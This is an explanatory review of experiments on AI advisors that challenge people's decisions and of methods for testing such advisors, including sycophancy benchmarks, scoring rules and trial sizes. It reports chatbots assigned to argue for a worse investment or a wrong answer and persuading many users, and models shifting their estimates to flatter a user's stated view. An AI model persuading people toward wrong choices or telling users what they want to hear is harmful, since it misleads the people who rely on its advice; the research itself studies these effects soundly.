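People sometimes make better decisions when an AI advisor challenges them, but the improvements in experiments so far are modest and uneven. A devil's advocate helped groups when it questioned another AI model's recommendation, but made no clear difference when it questioned the group's own opinion. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model they consulted was wrong, though it didn't clearly make them more accurate overall. Advisors that ask questions or comment on a person's reasoning look promising, but the evidence for them is thin. An investment experiment published in August 2026 showed that an advisor persuasive enough to talk people out of a mistake can also talk them out of a good choice.

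### A devil's advocate in a group discussion

Human devil's advocates tend to achieve less than colleagues who sincerely disagree, and the role can make them unpopular, which is not a concern for an AI model. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a large language model could play the role. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case with their group and predicted again. The majority view became the group's decision.

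The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training data. In the group exercise, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The participants had practised only on the kinds of case it handled better, so they had no warning of this weakness.

Some groups had no critic, and the rest had one of four, all running on GPT-3.5. Two challenged RiskComp's prediction, and two challenged the majority opinion in the group. One critic of each kind posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward, while the other took part throughout. The active critics checked each message and replied only if it contained an argument for the view they were challenging.

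Only the active critic that challenged RiskComp significantly improved accuracy compared with having no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points if groups were otherwise right 60% of the time. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four critics compared, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck could be as high as 20%. The gain also came mainly from familiar kinds of case, not from the defendants RiskComp judged badly. The critic had RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training data, so nothing in particular would have led it to push harder on those defendants' cases.

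The critics that challenged the majority were closer to what Woolley and McConnell or Srivatsan propose, and they made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments weren't convincing enough, or that criticism of people's own opinions made them less confident and less willing to talk. But only 17 groups had the active version of this critic, too few to rule out a useful effect. The overall difference in accuracy between challenging RiskComp and challenging the majority could also be chance (p = 0.064). Newer models also argue much better than GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

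In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used the newer GPT-4o in groups where disagreement was risky. They divided 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed ambition, and everyone believed the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made two decisions, such as which employee to promote. During one of the two decisions, an AI critic added a counterargument about every eight messages.

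With the critic, participants rated the quality of their decisions higher (5.89 out of 7, up from 5.31) and were more satisfied with how they had reached them. Juniors' ratings rose more than seniors', and one junior said of the discussion, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Participants also reported feeling safer speaking up, but that increase was small enough to be chance. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups chose better.

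User satisfaction is a poor substitute for that evidence. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the people who made the most accurate predictions rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5) than people without a critic did (4.4). An organisation that chose between critics by asking users how well the discussion went might have rejected the only one that improved accuracy.

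### Arguments for both answers

An advisor that argues for every option can challenge a person without knowing what they think. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this as a way for people to check the work of AI models that know more than they do. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own, then discussed the question with a chatbot and gave a final estimate. Before the discussion, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

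| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| Participants after the chatbot alone | 69% |
| Participants after both arguments and the chatbot | 73% |
| The model, when asked directly | 75% |

Chance could explain the difference between 69% and 73%, and people in either group would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers. But on questions the model had answered wrongly, people who had read both sides were right significantly more often. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

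The arguments seem to have worked by making people defer less to the model. The odds people gave the model's answer rose about fivefold on average among those who hadn't read the arguments, and about threefold among those who had. But the arguments didn't clearly reduce deference more when the model was wrong than when it was right. Someone who loses a little confidence in a correct answer may still choose it, which is why reading both sides could prevent some wrong answers without an obvious loss of correct ones.

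The group that read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what was true, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues think this happened because the other group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. Someone who always gives its answer a 75% chance of being right has an average squared error of 0.19, but if they learn to doubt it and always say 60%, their error rises to 0.21. Doubting the model improves people's judgment only if they doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones.

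### Checking the advisor's answer online

In Recchia and colleagues' larger experiment, people who did their own research became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. The 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions of the same kinds. For each one, they gave an estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time. Research also made a later batch of participants more confident in the model's wrong answers, even though they earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

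Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have counted any page that supported part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. If a long answer contains five true statements and one false one, most checks will support the model. Another possibility is that web pages were misleading on the same questions the model got wrong. Participants' research did help somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

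Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%, almost the same as those who had seen them. But their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer first may raise weak researchers' scores toward the model's and lower strong researchers' scores to it, though ten people are too few to be sure. If so, an advisor could harm strong researchers less by withholding its answer until they had examined the evidence.

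In the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their results offer little evidence about more demanding methods, such as debates over several rounds. They also re-examine an earlier experiment, by Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the chatbot when you don't. That strategy requires no skill at judging the chatbot's arguments, and it would stop helping once the chatbot could answer every question the person could.

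### An advisor with opposed politics

An advisor that seems neutral may also make people complacent, because they have less reason to check it. Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, had 2,500 people evaluate information with help from versions of GPT-4o given various political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. These benefits were larger when people encountered views opposed to their own.

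People trusted the partisan assistants less than their help deserved and gave the neutral ones too much credit. Using two assistants, one on either side of the person's own position, closed the gap between how much the assistants seemed to help and how much they actually helped. It also avoids the problem of a single opposed advisor bringing up evidence for only one side.

These results support opposition more strongly than most of the devil's advocate experiments do, but they concern a different kind of opposition. An assistant with a general political leaning isn't meant to rebut a particular belief, and will sometimes agree with someone from the other party. Also, the comparison was with a neutral assistant, so it doesn't show how much people gained over working alone.

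Whether people know which way an advisor leans also matters, because those who know can at least allow for it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which liberal or conservative models influenced the political decisions of Democrats and Republicans who didn't know the models were biased. Such decisions have no correct answer, so a shift toward the model's leaning can't count as an improvement.

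### Questions before recommendations

An advisor can also ask for the person's reasons before giving its opinion, to learn what they already know and what they may have missed.

Questions seem to work best when the advisor also supplies some knowledge. In a laboratory study of 80 people, *Thinking Assistants* (2023) found that an AI model that based its questions on expert knowledge guided people through important decisions better than models that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did neither. A manager who has never considered that a temporary discount might have caused strong sales may not think of it just because a chatbot asks, "What else could explain this?"

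The quality of the questions also matters. Half of Recchia and colleagues' 106 freelancers also received a prioritized list of AI-generated questions to research. In one example, the two possible Lojban translations of a sentence differed only in one verb, and the first item on the list was, sensibly, to look up both verbs. But experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help, and people who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly worse, but that disadvantage disappeared in the later batch, after the researchers changed the instructions and added the bonus.

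Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared an assistant that recommends trades with one that comments on the person's own reasoning. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from a list of 31 funds. After a first round without help, each person used both assistants, in random order. The recommending assistant had a button that produced a list of funds to buy or sell. The other, ExtendAI, asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then returned their text with comments in bold on risks and gaps they had overlooked.

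| | Recommendations | Comments on the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Funds examined | 13 | 20 |
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed | 43% | 67% |

The comments led to slightly better spread across countries, while the recommendations led to slightly better spread across industries. The differences were small compared with how much people varied, and the researchers didn't test whether they could be due to chance. No one wrote down their reasons without also receiving comments, so some of the benefit may have come from the writing, which took eight of the 17 minutes. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall.

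The most telling difference may be in how people used the advice. About 45% of their trades with the first assistant came directly from its recommendations. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the plan they had written beforehand. People therefore kept most of their own plan when using ExtendAI, and whether that was good depends on how sound the plan was. ExtendAI also had to read the plan before commenting, which exposed it to the kind of information that makes a model agree with the user. Reicherts and colleagues instructed it to look for blind spots, but they didn't test whether its comments on the same portfolio changed when the investor argued for the opposite trades.

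This kind of support can be quicker in other settings. Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation study by Zhang and others in which an AI system either recommended an airport to divert to or kept pilots informed while they chose one themselves. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and relied on it less blindly. Combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions.

### Comparing the designs side by side

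Most of these experiments tested only one kind of challenge, so their results are hard to compare. Reicherts and colleagues mention an exception, an experiment by Ma and others on classifying text. An AI model either recommended an answer, listed the points for and against every answer, or listed only the points against the answer the person favoured. Each approach had advantages, but none was best in every respect. The task was simple, so the results might differ for a business plan or a diagnosis.

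*Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025) is a more ambitious registered trial in which people judge new ideas with the help of a supportive, critical, balanced or ordinary chatbot. The plan was to collect 800 evaluations from people who work in the relevant field and 150 from business students between October and November 2025. The registry entry lists no results, and no paper seems to have appeared.

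The experiments on human critics left open whether a challenge works better before people have formed a view, and Just's design would help answer this. Some participants were to rate an idea before and after talking to the chatbot, and others only afterwards. But one planned measure of quality is how close a rating comes to the average of everyone's ratings. If most people overrate an idea, a chatbot could improve this score by leading the few who saw the idea's weaknesses to overrate it too.

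### Whether people keep listening to a critic

A critic that improves decisions in a single session may still fail at work if people learn to ignore it. Both group experiments contain signs of this. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated an argument or produced a question about information that nobody had, and one participant in Chiang and colleagues' experiment told the others, "Let the devil dance by its own." Lee and colleagues added a program that blocked repeated arguments, yet one senior said the critic was a useful trigger at first, but that over time, "I kind of tended to ignore it." These are individual remarks from short experiments, so they can't show how common the problem would be over months.

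Srivatsan's proposal, under which agreement without dissent would trigger a warning, makes the problem worse because commanders would know that an objection was coming whatever they proposed. As with a human devil's advocate, the objection would be no evidence against the plan. Suppose instead that a critic objects to 80% of the plans that will fail and 20% of those that will succeed. If a manager gives a plan a 70% chance of succeeding, an objection should lower her estimate to 37% and silence should raise it to 90%, so she would have good reason to keep listening. But a critic that selective must judge plans well, so it could simply give her its own estimate.

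One advantage of routine objections is that nobody has to take responsibility for raising them. Lee and colleagues think their critic helped mostly by making discussion freer, not through its arguments. A junior employee who sees a machine question the favoured candidate may find it easier to do the same. If that employee then raises a real objection, the group gets the sincere dissent that human experiments favour, even if everyone has stopped reading the critic's messages. This benefit is plausible but not established, because the change in how safe juniors felt was small and uncertain.

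The style of a challenge may also affect whether people take it seriously. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, cite work by Tanprasert and others on chatbots that debate with users. A persuasive style encouraged people to reflect more deeply, but a combative style led them to strengthen their own counterarguments. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) reviews research on AI models in this role and relays the advice that a good sparring partner should push people only as far as they are willing to go. That limit may keep people training, but someone about to make a serious mistake may need to be pushed further.

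People who can choose their advisor may also abandon the one that helps them most. The most accurate groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment thought they had done worst, and Lai and colleagues' participants undervalued the partisan assistants that improved their work. An employer could require people to use the critic, but they may then comply without thinking, as Artner and colleagues feared with structured techniques. Pairing two assistants with opposite leanings seems to address the trust problem better, at least on tasks like those in Lai and colleagues' study, where researchers have tried it.

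### When a persuasive advisor is wrong

An advisor that can change people's minds can move them toward the right answer or away from it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured both effects using an investment choice with a definite right answer. Their final sample of 3,700 people included some who played advisors or a bank. Investors decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the fund at the end, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

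The better provider depends on how much the investor puts in at a time. For someone who invests 45 units per purchase, the first provider leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units before any change in the index, and the second leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone who invests 100 units, the first leaves 89.2 and the second 91.2. The index affects both funds equally, so the wrong provider leaves the investor with less however the market moves.

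The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen amounts. In the experiment, though, it had to promote a provider chosen at random. Some investors used a chatbot with no stated owner. Others used one that they believed came from their bank, and knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. A third group talked to another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted fund.

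| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without professional training | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Compared with that baseline, the chatbot prevented many mistakes when it argued for the better fund and caused even more when it argued for the worse one. It was more persuasive than the human advisors in both cases. The difference was smaller, but still present, in a smaller test with people who said they worked as financial advisors.

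A devil's advocate has to argue against the person whether or not the person is right, so even an honest company's chatbot would sometimes promote the worse fund if it played this role. Greubel and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Of every 100 investors, about 64 would choose the better fund on their own. The estimate assumes that advice never pushes anyone away from the fund it promotes. If the chatbot argued against all 64, about 34 would still choose the better fund. If it argued against the other 36, about 24 would switch to the better fund. In total, about 58 of the 100 would choose the better fund, fewer than without advice, because most investors were right to begin with.

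This calculation is an illustration, since the investors never stated a leaning for the chatbot to oppose. A devil's advocate might also do less damage if users knew its role. But the chatbot would have corrected about two-thirds of the mistakes and still left the group worse off, so counting corrected mistakes is not enough to judge such an advisor.

The evidence that true claims are easier to argue for is limited. By the same calculation, the chatbot won over about 65% of the people who would have chosen the worse fund and 46% of those who would have chosen the better one. The arguments for the better fund may have been stronger, or the people who would have chosen wrongly may have been guessing and therefore easier to persuade. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning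 questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the right answer was more effective only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

Disclosing a possible conflict of interest didn't help investors resist. They knew that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell which advice to discount. More specific warnings might work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment that measured 2,144 people's belief in misconceptions, found that models were less persuasive when they seemed politically biased. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success at selling sponsored products. A warning that works may also lead people to discount the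 advisor's good arguments along with its bad ones.

People can learn from experience whom to trust if they find out who was right. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five questions with a chatbot that was reliably right or reliably wrong on the first four. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time on the last question and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that was not significant. In two of the four experiments, the last question was among those people had felt least sure about, which may have made them easier to persuade. But managers also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and they seldom get such quick feedback. A manager who drops a launch after a chatbot argues against it may never learn whether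 it would have succeeded.

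## How should an AI advisor be tested?

The best test of an AI advisor is whether people who use it end up with more accurate beliefs than similar people who don't. The test has to count the sound judgments the advisor spoils as well as the mistakes it corrects, so it must include cases in which the user starts out right. It also needs hundreds of people, and it needs to measure how confident they are as well as what they choose.

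### Why a sensible design isn't enough

Intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques largely because each one addressed a known flaw in human thinking and seemed to fix it, a quality Heuer and a co-author called face validity. According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer noted in 2009 that no US agency had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically. Agencies graded samples of their finished reports, but the graders didn't check whether the techniques had helped or whether the reports were accurate. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) held that lasting improvement requires systematic assessment of performance and feedback. The CIA's manual included the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) years before the trial with 50 British analysts found no gain in accuracy.

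AI advisors could spread in the same way, because it is easy to show that one works as designed. A model told to disagree will disagree, and a program that fills in an ACH table will complete every step, but neither result shows that anyone makes better decisions. Satisfaction is also a poor measure. Artner and colleagues point out that some readers of intelligence may care as much about whether a report helps them in a political dispute as about the quality of its analysis.

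A model could get a perfect score on many tests of sycophancy by following a simple rule. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published benchmarks. One counts how often a model shares the opinion a user has stated, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. Another counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, so a model that never changed its answer would also score perfectly. Ma and colleagues' test avoids this by also measuring whether a model corrects a wrong answer when it sees good evidence.

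### Counting the judgments an advisor spoils

Suppose 100 managers each face a yes-or-no choice, and 80 of them start out right. A contrarian advisor argues against all 100. It persuades half of the 20 who are wrong, correcting 10 mistakes, but also a fifth of the 80 who are right, creating 16 new ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If the advisor persuaded only 5% of the managers who were right, it would create 4 new mistakes, and accuracy would rise to 86%.

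Let a be the share of users who start out right, f the share of wrong users who switch, and g the share of right users who switch. Then:

Accuracy after advice = a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × f

The advice improves accuracy only if f ÷ g is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the share of users who start out right, f is the chance that the advisor persuades a wrong user, and g is the chance that it persuades a right one. The advisor must therefore be more than four times as likely to persuade a wrong user as a right one when 80% of users start out right, and more than 19 times as likely when 95% do. Because experts start out right more often than beginners, they are harder to help, even if both are equally open to persuasion.

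If a test includes only users who are wrong, a is zero and the formula reduces to f. Both versions of the advisor then score 50%, although one does harm and the other does good. A pushier advisor that persuaded 60% of wrong users and 40% of right ones would score higher on this test, but in ordinary use it would cut accuracy from 80% to 60%. The disasters that Woolley and McConnell cite to support their Chief Skeptic are a test of this kind.

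Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong users doesn't solve the problem, because the first contrarian would still raise accuracy from 50% to 65%. Researchers should report f and g separately, then put them into the formula with the share of users who are right in the setting where people will use the advisor.

These quantities already have names in research on how people rely on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice and how often people who start out right reject incorrect advice. For an advisor that opposes everyone, these rates are f and 1 − g. The same paper defines a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person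 moves to the system's answer. It would be 26% for the harmful contrarian and 14% for the helpful one, so judging advisors by their influence would favor the harmful advisor.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these rates can't show reliance when the person and the advisor agree from the start. A manager who goes from 70% to 95% confidence after a flattering conversation hasn't switched her answer, but the advice has affected her. A trial has to collect probabilities to detect that effect.

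### A trial with five groups

A trial could use invented business cases, so that the researchers know how strong the evidence is. Half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a short report that makes a planned product 70% likely to succeed, and the rest read one that makes it 30% likely. They all state which way they lean and how confident they are. They then receive further evidence, which favours success or failure either strongly (a likelihood ratio of 10) or weakly (a ratio of 3).

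A leaning counts as right if all the evidence together supports it. The table shows how confident a person should be in their original leaning at the end if they began at 70%.

| | Strong further evidence | Weak further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning was right | 96% | 88% |
| Leaning was wrong | 19% | 44% |

A sycophantic advisor could do well in the top row and a contrarian in the bottom left. Only an advisor that responds to the evidence can do well in all four cells. Assigning the first report at random matters because people who reach a wrong answer on their own may also be less careful or less informed, which could affect how they respond to advice.

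The researchers also assign each participant at random to one of five groups, all with the same file and the same amount of time.

| Group | What participants have besides the file | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing | Shows how well people do alone |
| Ordinary model | A chatbot with no special instructions | Shows the effect of AI as most people use it |
| Neutral facts | The main facts in random order, without arguments | Shows whether a plain summary would do as well |
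| Technique without AI | A written procedure, such as considering the opposite | Shows whether the technique works by itself |
| Technique with AI | A model that takes them through the same procedure | Shows what AI adds to the technique, and the technique to AI |

The test needs the neutral facts because a good result for the AI technique might otherwise mean only that people benefit from a summary. It needs the written procedure to determine whether the AI was necessary. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to this design, but they didn't test a technique or a neutral list of facts.

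The model should also answer every case by itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing people's final decisions with those the person or the AI would have made alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

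Asking people for a leaning may make them defend it. To measure that effect, the researchers could skip this step for some participants in every group and compare their final answers with the others'. People also give up a leaning they formed five minutes earlier more easily than a plan they have defended for months. The trial should therefore include some real questions on which participants already hold firm views, with answers that the researchers know but participants can't easily look up.

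### Scoring the final judgment

Researchers can grade people's final probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the probability a person gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a plan a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

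People can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the correct probability is q, the expected score for answering p is (p − q)² + q × (1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best answer is q. In a trial with invented cases, researchers know q and can compare people on (p − q)² alone, which removes the luck of how each case turned out.

The choice of measure can change the verdict on an advisor. The manager with a wrong leaning and weak evidence against it should end at 44%. Suppose a contrarian brings her down to 15%. She now makes the right yes-or-no choice, but her probability is slightly less accurate than it would have been without advice. Its squared error from 44% is 0.084, compared with 0.068 if she had ignored the evidence and stayed at 70%. The probability matters more if she also has to decide how much to spend on insurance or a backup plan.

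Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If managers are calibrated, about 70% of the plans they rate at 70% will succeed. Calibration isn't enough, because a manager could achieve it without telling good plans from bad ones. If 60% of plans succeed and she gives every plan 60%, she is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. A manager who correctly gives half the plans 90% and the other half 30% is also calibrated, but has a better (lower) score of 0.15.

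Coherence is easier to check because researchers don't need to know the outcomes. They can ask for the probability of success on one page and the probability of failure on another, then see whether the two add up to 100%, though coherent answers can still be badly mistaken.

To find out whether advice moved someone by the right amount, researchers can compare the change in the person's log odds (the logarithm of the odds) with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

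Belief change score = change in log odds toward the side the evidence favours ÷ log of the likelihood ratio

A score of one means the person moved the correct amount, a score between zero and one means they moved too little, and a score above one means they moved too far. The manager who should have gone from 70% to 44% would score about 0.55 if she stopped at 56%, and about 2.35 if she went down to 15%. A negative score would mean that evidence against her view had made her more confident in it.

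This score doesn't measure whether her starting point was justified. If the first report justified 70% and she said 90%, she could respond perfectly to the new evidence and still end up overconfident. Researchers therefore need to report the score alongside how far she is from the correct answer.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial with 25 people in each group will reliably detect only very large effects. For a comparison of two averages, a common approximation is:

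People per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations. The figure 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the standard used in *A power primer* (1992), with false alarms limited to 5%. With 25 people per group, d must be at least about 0.8 for the trial to have that chance. In the trial with 50 British analysts, one standard deviation of error was roughly 10 points, so ACH would have had to cut the average error from 21 points to about 13.

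Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. According to *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 people per group, and 0.2 takes 393. By the same approximation, detecting the accuracy gain of 0.12 standard deviations that Conlon and Schwardmann found would take almost 1,100 people per group if each made one decision, or about 5,400 for five groups.

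Researchers can recruit fewer people if each person makes several decisions. But they will need more people to find out whether an advisor helps mistaken users more than users who are right. That test compares two differences, each measured in half the sample, so it takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Researchers should decide in advance what improvement would justify the cost of the advisor, and recruit enough people to detect it.

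### Reversing the user's view

Some faults are easier to find by testing the model without human participants. A tester can ask the model about the same evidence from each side, as the manager did with her launch, and compare the two estimates. A benchmark without a user, such as HypoArena, doesn't allow this comparison.

The two messages must differ only in the user's view. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* shows how easily this goes wrong. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, reported that models gave in more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. But the early objections always named a rival answer, and some of the later ones didn't. Adding a rival answer to those later objections made models follow the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often and reversed the effect of timing in three of the five comparisons.

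Testers also need to ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary. A model that gives in on 20% of attempts still holds firm most of the time, so a test that records only its most likely answer will miss the problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* used 20 attempts per question.

Even in a carefully matched reversal, a model that takes some account of the user's opinion may be reasoning well, because that opinion can be evidence. To address this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the same opinion introduced by "I". If the opinion is useful only as evidence, it should have about the same effect whether it comes from the stranger or the user.

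The user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by 0.40, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 60%. But the stranger's opinion raised them by 0.32, so only 0.08 came from the opinion being the user's. For the smallest Llama model, the total was 1.16, and almost all of it came from the opinion being the user's. A test without the stranger would have shown that both models were sycophantic, but would have greatly exaggerated the problem in GPT-4o mini. Atwell and colleagues suspect that models take a lone stranger's opinion as a hint of what the user thinks, so the exaggeration may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

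### When there is no correct answer

Atwell and colleagues designed their method for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral. They compare a model's conclusion with what its own estimates imply. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E:

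P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates that a plan has a 50% chance of success, and that a favourable survey is twice as likely for a plan that will succeed as for one that will fail. If the survey is favourable, the model should raise its estimate to 67%. If it gives 67% to a neutral user but 85% to a user who likes the plan, its error rises from zero to 18 points. A tester can measure this without knowing how the plan turned out.

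In Atwell and colleagues' test, stating the user's view usually increased the error of models that had already moved too far in response to the evidence. It reduced the error of models that had moved too little, because the user's opinion happened to push them toward the right figure. Removing sycophancy from a model that moves too little could make its answers worse unless the developer also fixed that tendency.

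The method has limits. A model can be perfectly consistent with its own bad estimates. Its answers also depend on how the tester asks. The average error rose from about 0.31 to 0.43 when Atwell and colleagues asked models how many times out of ten they would predict an outcome, instead of asking for a probability. Another AI model wrote the evidence, most of which was meant to support the user's prediction. The results therefore provide little information about how models advise users whose views the evidence contradicts, which is where a good advisor matters most.

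For real decisions, another option is to have people grade the reasoning without knowing which advisor each decision maker used. US intelligence has written standards for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* argues that people who grade reports by these standards agree fairly well, that training improves their agreement, and that even beginners' grades match experts' moderately well. But well-argued reports can be wrong, and AI models are good at producing text that looks well argued, so grades are more useful for finding a missing alternative or a hidden assumption than for choosing the most accurate advisor.

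Decisions often depend partly on questions that later events will answer. Nobody can prove whether a company should enter a new market, but the company can find out whether a rival cut its prices by June. It can score the advisor's forecasts of such events and leave the rest of the advice unscored. For pure matters of taste, researchers can only check whether the advisor gave the same facts to people with opposite leanings.

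### Testing at work

An advisor that does well in a trial may still fail in an office, where people are busy and have careers to protect. A company could test the advisor there by randomly choosing which teams get it. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, since colleagues share advice. Gustafson argues that structured techniques leave a record that others can review as events develop, and that this feedback helps analysts improve. An AI advisor could automatically keep such a record of the user's first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the outcome.

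Outcomes at work are incomplete evidence, though, because they don't show whether a cancelled plan would have succeeded. Suppose a company has 100 plans, of which 70 would succeed, and it normally launches them all. A skeptical advisor persuades it to cancel 20 of the 30 plans that would fail and 30 of the 70 that would succeed. Of the 50 plans it launches, 40 succeed, so the success rate rises from 70% to 80%. But if a success earns as much as a failure loses, the company is worse off, because its successes now outnumber its failures by 30 instead of 40.

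One remedy is to score forecasts of events that the company will observe whatever it decides, such as a rival's prices. Another is to run small pilots of some cancelled plans, chosen at random, and see how many would have worked.

A field test should also last long enough for habits to form. If users learn to ignore a critic, f and g will both fall toward zero, and the advisor will become harmless and useless. If they learn when to trust it, only g will fall. At the end, the company could remove the advisor for a few weeks to see whether people now judge better alone or have come to depend on it.

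Testers should also check repeated conversations, because these give more room for the circular updating that Batista and Griffiths describe. They could have some participants discuss a plan with the advisor again on a day when no new evidence has arrived. Participants' confidence might change because they notice something they had missed, but if it keeps rising across many conversations and many users, the advisor is amplifying their beliefs.

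### Biases of the model's own

A model that ignores the user's view can still be biased. Suppose it leans towards military force, and users treat its advice as evidence that doubles the odds of force working. A president who starts out 70% confident that force will work would move to 82%, and a minister who starts at 30% would move to 46%. The model would pass the reversal test because it gave both the same advice, but it would still have amplified the president's prior.

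The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a benchmark to test for such leanings. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes its 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs, designed by international relations scholars. According to *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, also from CSIS, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models tended to choose escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama chose de-escalation. All eight models recommended escalation more readily to the United States, Britain and France than to China or Russia.

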